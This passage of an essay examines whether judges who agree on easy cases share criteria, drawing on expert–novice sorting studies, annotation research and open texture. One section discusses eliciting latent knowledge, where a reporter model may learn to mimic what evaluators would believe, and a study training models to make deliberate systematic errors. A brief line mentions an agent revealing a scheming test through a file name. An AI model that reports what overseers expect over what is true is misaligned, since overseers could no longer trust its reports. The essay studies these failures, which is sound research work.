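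Mancoridis and colleagues add that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways, which is why a short exam can test a whole course. If H is small, the easy cases might include a keystone set for it after all.

The objection can work in two ways, the first of which is to raise the starting probability. If the company starts at 0.9, twenty agreements on easy items raise the probability to 0.94. The company may be right to be confident, but nearly all its confidence comes from what it already believed about people rather than from the agreement.

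The other way is to argue that misunderstandings usually show up even on easy cases, which would make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose that judges with different criteria agreed on only 80% of easy items. Twenty agreements would then raise the company's confidence from 0.3 to 0.96. The argument is plausible for a word like "dog", since a child who thinks every four-legged animal is a dog will soon call a cat one.

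It is less plausible for adults judging medical answers. If an adult had ever thought that taking twenty painkillers at once was safe, a parent, a packet label or a bad experience would probably have corrected them by now. Everyday life corrects the misunderstandings that easy cases would expose, so the ones adults still have tend to be those that easy cases don't reveal.

Shared standards of similarity also help least when training has changed one of the two people. The lay judge groups the ibuprofen answer with the paracetamol answer because both recommend a modest dose of a familiar painkiller, while the pharmacist groups it with other combinations that strain the kidneys. She began with the same inherited sense of similarity as he did, but she no longer groups medicines by it, much as Polanyi's medical student no longer saw only ribs and blotches. The defence therefore gives us reason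 to expect ten lay judges to agree with one another about the ibuprofen, but no reason to expect them to agree with her. The groups that Marti and colleagues found suggest that even lay people differ more than the defence implies.

The comparison with exams does not support the argument either. A short exam works because the examiner knows the common mistakes and picks questions that expose them, whereas a company that picks easy items gets ones that hardly anyone misjudges. If lay misunderstandings of "safe" are few and structured, the company can test for them with a handful of items that people with those misunderstandings would judge wrongly. Adding more easy items, such as headaches and toothaches, would not expose the misunderstandings.

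No part of this defence applies to AI systems used as judges, since they do not have human ancestors or human schooling. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make "alien mistakes" that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

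### What a model learns from easy verdicts

Developers who train a model on human verdicts face the same problem, because more than one rule can fit the verdicts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. The system can carry out plans too complicated for the owners to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that accurately predicts what the camera will show after such a plan must in some sense represent the tampering. The owners want to train a "reporter" that uses this knowledge to tell them whether the diamond is still there.

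Developers can train a reporter, a model that answers questions about a scene, only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They have to hope that it will answer honestly about the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions. If the people who label the simple scenes never make a mistake, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people do make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

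A model trained on a lay judge's verdicts about headaches and toothaches could similarly learn either which answers are safe or which answers the judge would mark safe. If it learned the second rule, it would approve the ibuprofen.

In one example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a model is trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's opinion instead, and the difference will appear only with code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that this can happen with any training strategy that is indifferent between "robustly capable" agents, meaning agents that act optimally for some goal under any change in circumstances. If the evaluator's feedback is perfect in training but would be wrong in some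 other situation, such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

The theorem about perfect feedback establishes what may happen but not how likely it is. The proofs also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so they don't cover the differences between people's categories that interested Kuhn.

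The training set would need to include a keystone set for the two rules "what is true" and "what the evaluator would say". The items that distinguish these rules are exactly those the evaluator gets wrong, so if he labels them himself, his labels will reward the simulator. A company that trains a model on medical answers can avoid this problem by paying a pharmacist to label the sore knee item, but that solution isn't available for questions that no human expert can answer.

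Developers might also look inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. In one set of sums, for example, the model learned to accept answers whose first digit was one too high when Bob was named. The researchers then used only Alice's easy questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On those questions, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so the probe could learn to look for either.

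On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe recovered on average 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, so it had mostly learned to track the correct answer. A learner therefore does not always pick up a rule just because the evidence allows it. On a set of science questions, though, the same kind of probe recovered only 40%. The models were also small by today's standards, and their errors followed simple patterns that the researchers had chosen.

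Other researchers have asked more directly whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard each question in six benchmarks was from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

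1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

One study sorted each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, trained a model on one level and tested it on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and across large gaps it sometimes left the model worse than before. A question's difficulty for models had little to do with human measures such as school grade. Questions that people consider easy may therefore not be easy for the model that learns from them.

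Kordi and colleagues used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The training method seems to matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. *MetaLint* (2025) reports that models trained on programming rules whose violations are easy to detect got better at detecting violations of harder rules once the training included comparisons between better and worse outputs.

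Hard examples can teach things that easy ones do not. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes translation models trained to use the right technical terms. With the same amount of data, models trained only on easy examples got 78.7% of the terms right, and models trained only on hard ones got 89.9%. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of that improvement.

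In all these experiments the researchers had a reliable answer key for the hard items. A model could score low because it had learned the wrong rule or because it had learned the right one but couldn't apply it, and the experiments were not designed to separate the two. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure generalisation without such a key. They suggest experimenting on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. For instance, a company could train a model on lay verdicts about headaches and toothaches, then ask pharmacists to check its verdict on the sore knee.

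## Experts and novices who agree for different reasons

The lay judge and the pharmacist are fictional, so their example shows only that two people could agree for different reasons. Psychologists have looked for real cases by asking experts and novices to sort the same cards into piles. Sorting reveals more than a yes-or-no verdict because even ten cards can be divided into piles in 115,975 ways, so two people with different criteria are unlikely to produce the same piles by chance.

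### Physics problems sorted by object or by law

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*) gave 24 mechanics problems from a university textbook to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just completed a semester of mechanics. Each person had to group the problems by how similar their solutions would be. They were not allowed pencil and paper, so they could not solve the problems first.

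The two groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for the PhD students and 8.6 for the undergraduates, and people made nearly the same piles again when they sorted the cards a second time. But the piles contained different problems. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the PhD students grouped two problems that looked quite different but that a physicist would solve with the same law, the conservation of energy. When asked for their reasons, the undergraduates mostly named objects and the PhD students mostly named laws. Only five of the 20 categories that people described appeared in both groups.

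Angular motion was the largest category that both groups used, and it suggests how ordinary textbook problems can hide the difference in their reasoning. A chapter on rotation is full of wheels, turntables and merry-go-rounds, so a student who groups problems by spinning objects will make much the same pile as a physicist who groups them by angular motion. Chi and colleagues took three problems from each of eight chapters, so their cards probably contained some of this overlap.

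They then assembled 20 new problems that roughly crossed the objects with the laws. One pair differed only in the final question, which changed the law a solver needed. To see why crossing helps, suppose there are nine problems, one for each combination of three objects (springs, ramps and pulleys) with three laws. Someone who sorts by object makes three piles of three, and so does someone who sorts by law, but no two problems end up together in both sorts. If every spring problem had needed the first law, every ramp problem the second and every pulley problem the third, the two people would have made identical piles.

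On the crossed problems, an undergraduate who had taken one mechanics course sorted by object. He described one pile as "always a block of some mass hanging down", although some of its problems called for an analysis of forces and others for conservation of energy. He also labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the main law in each was conservation of momentum. A graduate student and a professor sorted by law, though the researchers thought the graduate student had misplaced four problems and the professor one. A fourth-year physics student sorted partly by law and partly by object. He recognised force problems but separated the ones with springs from the ones with pulleys.

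Chi and colleagues report only these four sorts for the crossed problems, and the professor had already spent time thinking about how to solve them. So although the second study has the better design, it has much less data.

Another part of the work bears on premise 3, the step from shared features to a shared concept. Eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them decide how difficult each of the 20 problems was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the novices had circled almost all of these too. But when two physicists and two students explained how they would approach each problem, the students cited things the text mentioned, such as friction or gravity. The physicists cited conditions they had worked out from the text, such as the absence of external forces. An expert and a novice can therefore pick out the same words as important and still use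 different criteria, because the expert relies on what she infers from them.

Later attempts to repeat the sorting experiment have had mixed results. Veldhuis used a larger sample of 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors, according to *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012). Mason and Singh write in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* that his study corroborated and extended the original. But *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate" and adds that the original set of cards is unavailable.

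In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh ran their own version of the 1981 experiment, using some of the same problems. They compared graduate students with three introductory classes of more than 100 students each. They found a large overlap between the graduate students and the introductory students in calculus-based physics, and they describe their findings as contrasting with the 1981 experiment. The eight undergraduates in that experiment were evidently too few to represent novices in general. Some people with little training already sort problems by physical law, so a researcher cannot tell from a judge's level of training which criterion that judge uses.

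### Fish by form and by use

In physics, the novices' criterion was worse for solving problems, since the objects in a problem don't show how to solve it. Novices can use a better criterion with animals and plants. In *Form or Function*, Boster and Johnson (1989) asked sport fishermen, and college students who knew little about fish, to sort cards with pictures and names of fish. The students sorted by body shape because the pictures gave them little else to use. The fishermen considered both shape and what they knew about using the fish, such as how hard it fights on the line and whether it is good to eat.

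The fishermen agreed with one another less than the students did because they had several criteria to choose from and did not all choose the same one. The students agreed closely because they had only one kind of information, like the lay judges who all accept the ibuprofen answer. But in this case that information was a good guide to the scientific classification, since related fish tend to have similar bodies, so the students' piles matched it more closely than the fishermen's did.

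Whether the fishermen count as the experts depends on the question. They know more than the students about which fish to keep for dinner, but the students' piles more closely matched how the fish are related.

### What makes a good example of a tree

In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) studied three kinds of expert from the Chicago area: taxonomists who worked mainly in research and education, landscapers who chose trees for particular settings, and parks maintenance workers who planted, pruned and removed trees. Each expert sorted cards naming 48 kinds of tree into groups that "go together by nature", then combined those groups into larger ones and divided them into smaller ones to produce a classification with several levels.

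The taxonomists' classifications matched the scientific one almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. The landscapers made more piles based on purpose, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees, than the other groups did. The maintenance workers' main practical category was weed trees, which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Although the three occupations gave people different reasons to care about trees, piles based on botany or appearance were the most common kind overall, and a statistical test found a consensus among the 24 experts about which trees were similar.

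In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) then compared 24 tree experts from the same project with 20 undergraduates. Everyone rated each of the 48 kinds from 1 to 7 on how good an example of a tree it was. Psychologists had generally expected the best example of a natural category to be the most average one, as a robin is a more ordinary bird than a penguin. The researchers tested this by comparing the ratings with properties of the trees, including how similar each was to the others, how tall it grows, how often the experts had sorted it as a weed, and how familiar it was.

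The undergraduates' ratings depended almost entirely on familiarity. With the other properties held constant, the correlation between familiarity and rating was 0.88, and no other property predicted their ratings reliably. The experts rated tall trees higher than average ones (a correlation of 0.54) and weedy trees lower (−0.59). Similarity to other trees mattered less to them.

These criteria are very different, but the two groups agreed about some trees at both ends of the scale. The table lists six of the 48 trees. Rank 1 is the best example of a tree or the most familiar name.

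| Tree | Experts' rank | Undergraduates' rank | Typical height (feet) | Times sorted as a weed | Familiarity rank among undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White oak | 1 | 5 | 65 | 0 | 2 (joint) |
| Sugar maple | 2 | 7 | 68 | 0 | 6 |
| Green ash | 10 | 36 | 55 | 0 | 37 |
| Tulip tree | 18 | 48 | 43 | 1 | 38 |
| Tree of heaven | 41 | 43 | 50 | 14 | 41 (joint) |
| Amur maple | 46 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

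The tree of heaven is as clear an example as these experiments provide of experts and undergraduates agreeing for different reasons. Both groups thought it a poor example of a tree. The experts knew it as a weed that sprouts from cracks in the pavement, while most of the undergraduates barely knew it. White oak does well by both groups' standards because it is tall, no expert called it a weed, and the undergraduates had heard of it.

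The experts' five highest-rated trees were all among the undergraduates' top seven, so a researcher who had asked only about those five would have found excellent agreement. But none of the experts' next five was in the undergraduates' top ten, and across all 48 trees the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.38.

The undergraduates also seem to have relied on the trees' names. Few of them had heard of the Amur maple, but they rated it, along with other maples, as the best example of a tree. Lynch and colleagues suggest that novices expect all maples to be much alike, so the word "maple" was enough. Experts knew that the Amur maple is one of the shortest trees on the list.

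The experts also differed among themselves. Height and weediness both predicted the landscapers' and taxonomists' ratings. For the maintenance workers, weediness was the main predictor, and the effect of height was too weak to be reliable. Yet the ratings of any two of these groups correlated at 0.75 to 0.81. The differences in criteria are tentative because there were only five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten maintenance workers, but they suggest that experts too can make similar judgments using somewhat different criteria.

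One weakness of the study is that nobody can be wrong about how good an example of a tree something is, at least not in the way the lay judge is wrong about ibuprofen. Undergraduates may also have given unfamiliar names low ratings because they didn't know what else to say, though that would still be a reason the experts didn't share. A strength is that the researchers worked out the criteria from the pattern of ratings, so the result doesn't depend on people's ability to explain themselves.

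### The same label for different reasons

Lay people can also agree with each other for different reasons. The best counts of how often this happens come from natural language inference, a task used to test how well computers understand text. A person reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). Researchers who collected explanations with the labels noticed that people often gave the same label but explained it differently. The researchers call this within-label variation.

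*LiTEx* (2025) divides the explanations into eight kinds. Six rely on the text, for instance on two words having similar meanings or on something the first sentence does not mention. The other two rely on world knowledge. In one example, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", to explain the same label, but one wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Asking them only to point to their evidence would not have revealed that their reasons differed.

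A trained annotator classified the explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs, each with one agreed label and three explanations. For 613 pairs (61%), the explanations were of more than one kind. The proportion was 78% for pairs labeled entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral.

This count probably includes some pairs whose explanations don't reflect different criteria. The annotator split some long explanations in two, which added 102 explanations, so a few pairs may have two kinds of reason only because one writer gave both. Even if that were true of 102 pairs, 511 would remain, or 51%. A more serious problem is that some of the differences are slight. For one pair of sentences, the question is whether a person outdoors "with a pile of coconuts on the ground" is near a pile of coconuts. One explanation is that being "with" the pile implies being near it. Another is that someone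 who is with the pile on the ground is near it. The annotator put the first under word meaning and the second under knowledge of the world, though few readers would call them different reasons.

The writers were also explaining a label they had been given, so they may have been inventing reasons for someone else's verdict. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using two collections, LiveNLI and VariErr, in which each person chose a label and explained that choice. It compared four people from each collection. When all four chose the same label, two of their explanations were of the same kind 62% of the time in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr. When the four were spread over all three labels, the figures were 54% and 50%. In LiveNLI, then, people who all chose the same label were only slightly more likely to give the same kind of reason than people who were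 spread over all three.

Annotators also differed in the kinds of reasons they tended to give. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations and another did so in 16%, although both worked on the same sentences.

Hong and colleagues then found that people who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to give the same label, but people who gave the same label often had different kinds of reason. Part of this asymmetry may arise because there were eight kinds of reason and only three labels, which left more room to differ about reasons, although the statistic they used corrects for chance agreement. Premise 2 depends on the less reliable inference, from matching verdicts to a shared basis for them.

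Annotators can also give the same reason but reach different verdicts. For one item, they judged the statement that an author's hunches about what goes wrong in managing agencies were unrealistic. Two annotators noted that the text didn't address this, but one concluded that the question was open and the other that the statement was false.

### Evidence that lay and expert criteria are alike

Some findings suggest that experts and laypeople have more in common than the sorting experiments imply. In the 1960s Jared Diamond observed that the Fore people of New Guinea divided the local vertebrates into kinds that matched zoologists' species almost perfectly. A common explanation is that certain features occur together in nature. Animals with feathers also have beaks and wings, so people who attend to different features will still find the same divisions.

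The Fore knew the animals around them well, but the explanation should hold for novices too, and it would account for the students' success with fish. However, it doesn't require people to use the same criterion. A zoologist might identify a bird by its anatomy and a Fore hunter by its call. They would agree as long as the anatomy and the call always occur together, just as zoologists who look for hearts agree with those who look for kidneys.

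Experts also keep some lay habits. Scientific American reports a study in which biology professors, like undergraduates, were significantly worse at classifying plants than animals. The professors did better than the undergraduates overall, but not much better at classifying nonliving things such as clouds and rivers. This is good evidence that lay and expert judgement share something. In this case it leads to mistakes, so a professor and an undergraduate who agreed about a plant might both be wrong for the same reason.

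*Explaining Expert Categorisation* argues on theoretical grounds that experts classify much more like laypeople than researchers have assumed. It holds that things can resemble one another in more than one way, so they are not simply similar or dissimilar, and that both laypeople and experts rely on explanations when they classify. All the results of the sorting experiments are compatible with this view. A landscaper who groups trees by whether they will damage a pavement and a taxonomist who groups them by descent may both be using explanations, but they have different things to explain.

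The tree studies support a different objection, that the way people sort cards may not reveal how they make other judgments. Landscapers sorted trees partly by their uses, but relied on scientific relationships when judging which trees would share an unfamiliar property. The taxonomists made no piles based on use, yet weediness strongly predicted which trees they thought were good examples. So people use different criteria for different tasks, and a researcher can't learn how a pharmacist judges safety by asking her to sort medicines.

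Lynch and colleagues describe a similar result for birds. Scott Atran asked Itza' Maya people in Guatemala and students at the University of Michigan to sort pictures of birds. In both groups' sorts, small perching birds, such as sparrows, were the most similar to other birds on average. The students also thought these were the truest birds, but the Itza' chose birds such as the wild turkey, which they described as beautiful and good to eat. The groups agreed about similarity but meant different things by a true bird.

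The objection that criteria may change with the task weakens the conclusion that Chi's undergraduates always think about physics in terms of objects, since they might think differently when they have an hour to solve a problem on paper. But it does not support the claim that agreement on easy cases shows shared concepts. If criteria do change with the task, agreement on one task is even weaker evidence about the criteria judges will use on another.

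The physics and text studies also depend on what people said about their reasons, and Polanyi gave grounds for doubting that experts can state everything they rely on. People who share a criterion may describe it differently, as with the coconuts, and people with different criteria may give the same explanation because they learned it at school. The tree ratings are better evidence on this point because the different criteria showed up in the ratings themselves.

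### Where agreement for different reasons is likely

Nobody has measured how often lay and expert judges who agree do so for different reasons. The closest estimate comes from the text studies, in which 24% to 38% of pairs of explanations were of different kinds even when everyone had chosen the same label. These figures are based on written explanations from a few annotators, without a comparison between experts and laypeople, and cannot be applied to medicine. Together with the findings on trees, though, they indicate that agreement for different reasons is common enough that a researcher needs evidence before ruling it out.

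Laypeople and experts are most likely to agree for different reasons when laypeople have a cue that requires no training and usually gives the expert's answer, such as the objects in a textbook problem or a tree's familiar name. Such agreement is also more likely when judges have only two or three verdicts to choose from, because different criteria then often lead to the same verdict. Chi's undergraduates and PhD students would probably have agreed about nearly every card if asked only whether it described a mechanics problem.

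Experts and novices are less likely to agree for different reasons when everybody has learned the fact that decides the case, as with taking twenty painkillers at once. In classifying animals and plants, such agreement may be common but do little harm, because the different cues occur together in nature. Where experts have practical purposes, they may not even have a single criterion for laypeople to share, as the fishermen and the maintenance workers show.

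Everyday medical advice is more like the textbook than like the animals of New Guinea. Nothing in nature links a gentle tone to a safe combination of drugs, any more than it links springs to the conservation of energy. The gentle tone and the safe combination go together only as long as the people or systems that write the answers keep pairing them.

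## Why verdicts diverge on hard cases

The lay judge and the pharmacist give opposite verdicts when an answer is good in tone or safety but not both, as with the ibuprofen answer. People can disagree about a hard case for several reasons, and only one of them shows that the two were already judging different things when they agreed about the headache.

### Four causes and their remedies

The lay judge in the medication example uses a different criterion from the pharmacist. He judged the headache answer by tone and dose too, so in his case the disagreement about the sore knee does show that they had agreed about the headache for different reasons. Facts about ramipril won't help him much while he marks answers by their tone. The company has to teach him to ask, as the pharmacist does, whether the advice could harm this patient, or stop relying on him for answers whose tone may be a poor guide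 to their safety.

Another lay judge might already ask the pharmacist's question but lack information. For every answer, he looks at the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines, and asks whether the advice could harm that person. He marked the paracetamol answer about the headache safe because the woman was young and healthy and took nothing else, which was also the pharmacist's reason. He notices the ramipril, but he has never heard of it and assumes that it doesn't matter, so he marks the ibuprofen answer safe. This verdict is as wrong as that of a judge who goes by tone, but he reached it by asking the same question as the pharmacist, and a sentence about how the drugs interact would be enough for him to correct it.

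Whether a lay judge has a different criterion or only lacks information depends on how finely one describes the criterion. If the criterion is "could this harm the patient?", the careful layman shares it with the pharmacist. If it is a list of combinations to reject, he doesn't, because his list is shorter. Quine's doubts about separating meaning from collateral information apply here too. In practice, a company can use the same test as for a difference in categories, which is to tell the judge the missing fact and see whether he changes his mind. If he does, it is reasonable to say that he shared the criterion.

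A judge can also share the criterion and know the facts but apply them less skilfully. Suppose a lay judge has a leaflet that warns against ibuprofen for people who take these two drugs and have weak kidneys. He reads forty answers in an afternoon and skims past the blood test, which the man with the sore knee mentions last. The pharmacist would not miss it, because she looks for such results every day. Practice with feedback, a checklist or more time would help the lay judge.

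A majority vote among several such judges can also help if they make their mistakes independently. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. Voting does not correct a wrong criterion, since five judges who go by tone will all accept the ibuprofen.

Finally, the concept may not settle the case. Suppose an answer recommends a painkiller to a woman with severe arthritis. The drug would let her walk to the shops again but would give her a small chance of a bleeding ulcer. The lay judge and the pharmacist both know how small the chance is, but the lay judge marks the answer not safe and the pharmacist marks it safe, because nobody has told them how much risk a "safe" answer may carry. Both may also have weighed risk against benefit in the headache and toothache cases, where any sensible limit gives the same verdict. More facts or practice would not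 resolve their disagreement, and another pharmacist might agree with the lay judge. The company has to choose a limit and write it on the form, or accept that some items have no single right verdict.

A set of disagreements often has several causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lay judge and a pharmacist disagree about 20 answers out of 100. Other pharmacists are divided on 4 of these. The lay judge changes his mind about another 9 after reading a fact sheet on the drugs, and about 3 more after rereading the answers slowly. At most 4 disagreements remain as evidence that he uses a different criterion, so counting all 20 would overstate that evidence at least fivefold.

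### Cases that past usage leaves open

The company could settle the arthritis case by naming a number. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts also have gaps that nobody can close in advance, a feature he called "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

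Waismann imagined an animal that looked like a cat and purred when he stroked it, but later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after it died. One could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. People have never needed a rule for such an animal, so their past use of "cat" does not settle which it is.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" and "heap" are vague because people apply them inconsistently to ordinary things. A more precise rule can fix this, such as calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" need not be vague in actual use, but it has open texture. Waismann asked what we should call a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. We can write a rule for that substance, but not for cases nobody has thought of.

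*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not adequately separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The story of the cat is open to this objection because it begins with the question of whether a speaker can be certain that there is a cat next door. Shapiro and Roberts advise against reading too much into that wording. They think the important point is that usage leaves the new case open, and that knowing more about the animal would not settle it.

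Shapiro and Roberts take the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Then medicine made it possible for these to be different women. Two speakers who had agreed about every mother they had ever met could now disagree about which woman was the mother, without either misunderstanding the word. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often becomes visible when something speakers took for granted stops being true. A community can then decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word have more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

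Calling an answer "safe to follow" also assumes that it can be judged on its own. Suppose a new system reads a patient's blood pressure from his watch every morning and tells him how much of a drug to take that day. A message might be harmless to follow for one day but dangerous to follow for a month, and the system will normally send a new one the next day. The pharmacist can predict the effects of each dose better than the lay judge can, but her training doesn't settle whether a message counts as safe when its safety depends on the next one.

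Philosophers often reply that some words, such as "gold", refer to natural kinds, so future science will settle the cases that present usage does not. This was part of Putnam's picture of deference. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the metaphysics behind it, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. The reply is plausible for "gold" and "damages the kidneys" but much less so for "safe to follow", because no discovery in chemistry or medicine could show how a company should count a message that depends on tomorrow's message.

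In *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described how such gaps may close. He imagined isolated islanders who have never seen an aircraft and have only used "bird" for birds. When a bomber flies over and lands in front of them, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count planes as birds. If the bomber instead crashes unseen in the jungle, and they find it months later with the crew camping around the wreck, they call it a great silver house and do not go on to count planes as birds.

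In both versions, the islanders had used "bird" in exactly the same way until the bomber arrived, and in neither do they feel that they have changed its meaning. Wilson concluded that their earlier usage had left open whether the word applied to planes, and that the circumstances in which they met the first one settled it. He was arguing against the assumption that a word stands for one definite property from the start, and that this property fixes the right answer in every later case.

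Islanders who called a bomber a "bird" were not necessarily making a mistake, because nothing they had done showed that they meant a kind of animal rather than a kind of flying thing. It would be reasonable to say that the word had always meant a biological kind if they had biologists to defer to, but they had no biologists.

Experts could diverge in the same way. Suppose two teams of pharmacists have agreed about every answer so far, and both then judge the system that adjusts the dose each morning. One team first sees the system's messages mixed in with ordinary medical answers, and marks many of them unsafe because a patient could go on following them for weeks. The other team first sees the system on a ward, next to insulin pumps, and marks the same messages safe because the device corrects itself. Each team thinks it is applying "safe" as it always has. As with a disagreement about Quine's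 black swan, this is no reason to suspect that their earlier agreement rested on different reasons.

### Texts that divide every kind of judge

We would expect an unsettled case to divide experts as well as laypeople. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for this pattern in political texts. They chose one concept from each of 14 published political science studies, such as negative campaigning, gun control or climate security. For each concept, they drew 100 texts from the original study and asked several kinds of judge whether the concept applied, yes or no.

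Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, judged all the texts, as did three human coders, who were the researchers themselves. The researchers are PhD students with a background in political science, but they had no training as coders and did not discuss difficult texts with one another. They also recruited 165 crowd workers. Each judged 20 texts from one study, half of them the texts that divided the models least and half the texts that divided them most. Everyone who worked on a concept used the same codebook, a short set of instructions defining that concept.

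Agreement among the three coders varied widely by concept. On average, a pair of coders gave the same verdict on 98.7% of texts for negative campaigning but on only 53.3% for emotive rhetoric, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses.

To find out whether people and models struggled with the same texts, the researchers compared the models with one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed about it and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven studies where coders agreed more, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

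The models also disagreed with one another on these texts. If a proportion p of the models answers yes, the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement will differ is 2p(1 − p). In the more reliable studies, this chance averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. Crowd workers were less consistent on both kinds of text, but the same measure also rose for them, from 0.27 to 0.37.

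Two experts on climate security and three on fiscal policy then judged the 20 crowd texts from two of the studies. All five had doctorates in political science and worked or published on their topic. The table gives the percentage of identical verdicts within and between groups.

| Who is compared | Texts that divided the models least | Texts that divided the models most |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 93.3% | 60.0% |
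| Coders with one another | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Models with one another | 98.6% | 57.1% |
| Crowd workers with one another | 60.4% | 65.6% |
| Experts with coders | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Experts with crowd workers | 68.3% | 65.8% |

Agreement among the models fell on the hard cases partly because the researchers chose the texts by how much the models disagreed, but the drop among the experts was not built in this way. Despite knowing the subject, the experts agreed with one another no more than the students did, which counts against the idea that the students were divided only because they lacked information. This evidence is limited, since each study had at most three experts and ten texts of each kind.

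The crowd workers did not fit the pattern in these two studies. Experts agreed with one another on 93.3% of the least divisive texts but with crowd workers on only 68.3%, so premise 1 of the argument from easy cases looks doubtful here. Ambiguity cannot explain this gap, because the experts hardly disagreed about these texts. The workers may have paid less attention, misunderstood the codebook or used some other criterion, and their yes-or-no verdicts do not show which.

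### What a clearer codebook changed

Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote one codebook to see whether clearer instructions would reduce disagreement. Three coders had to decide whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises dealt mainly with an opponent's politics or with military matters. The new version gave two worked examples of each kind. Agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, although two of the smaller ones did worse with the longer instructions.

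One of the coders had written the new codebook, and all three were judging texts they had seen before, so familiarity may have contributed to the improvement. The crowd result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned different workers to the old and new versions. The probability that two workers' verdicts differed was 0.42 with the old version and 0.29 with the new one. The workers' agreement with the coders was also higher with the new version, at 66% compared with 60%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

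These results support the explanation that the original instructions did not settle how to code some texts. Similar questions came up for other concepts. For instance, when a speaker at the United Nations described climate change as a threat to his country's survival, coders had to decide whether that description alone made climate change a matter of security. A rule can settle that question, so in Waismann's terms the codebook had a fault that more accurate rules can remedy.

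Worked examples can increase agreement between coders in several ways. They may have settled an open question, or made coders better at applying a criterion they already shared. They may also have brought coders to the same criterion, if one had been counting every mention of politics and another had been looking for the main topic. The increase in agreement does not show which of these happened.

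The fall in agreement among experts is ambiguous in the same way, because people also disagree about questions that have a right answer but are hard. Suppose every text has a correct verdict, and each expert finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 93.3% corresponds to an accuracy of about 96.5%, and agreement of 60% to about 72%. The experts' verdicts are therefore consistent with some texts having no right answer, but also with all of them having one and some being harder to judge. Nakamura and colleagues prefer the first interpretation and conclude that researchers should not automatically count a model's disagreement with a person as the model's error. That conclusion is reasonable on either interpretation, since the person could be wrong instead.

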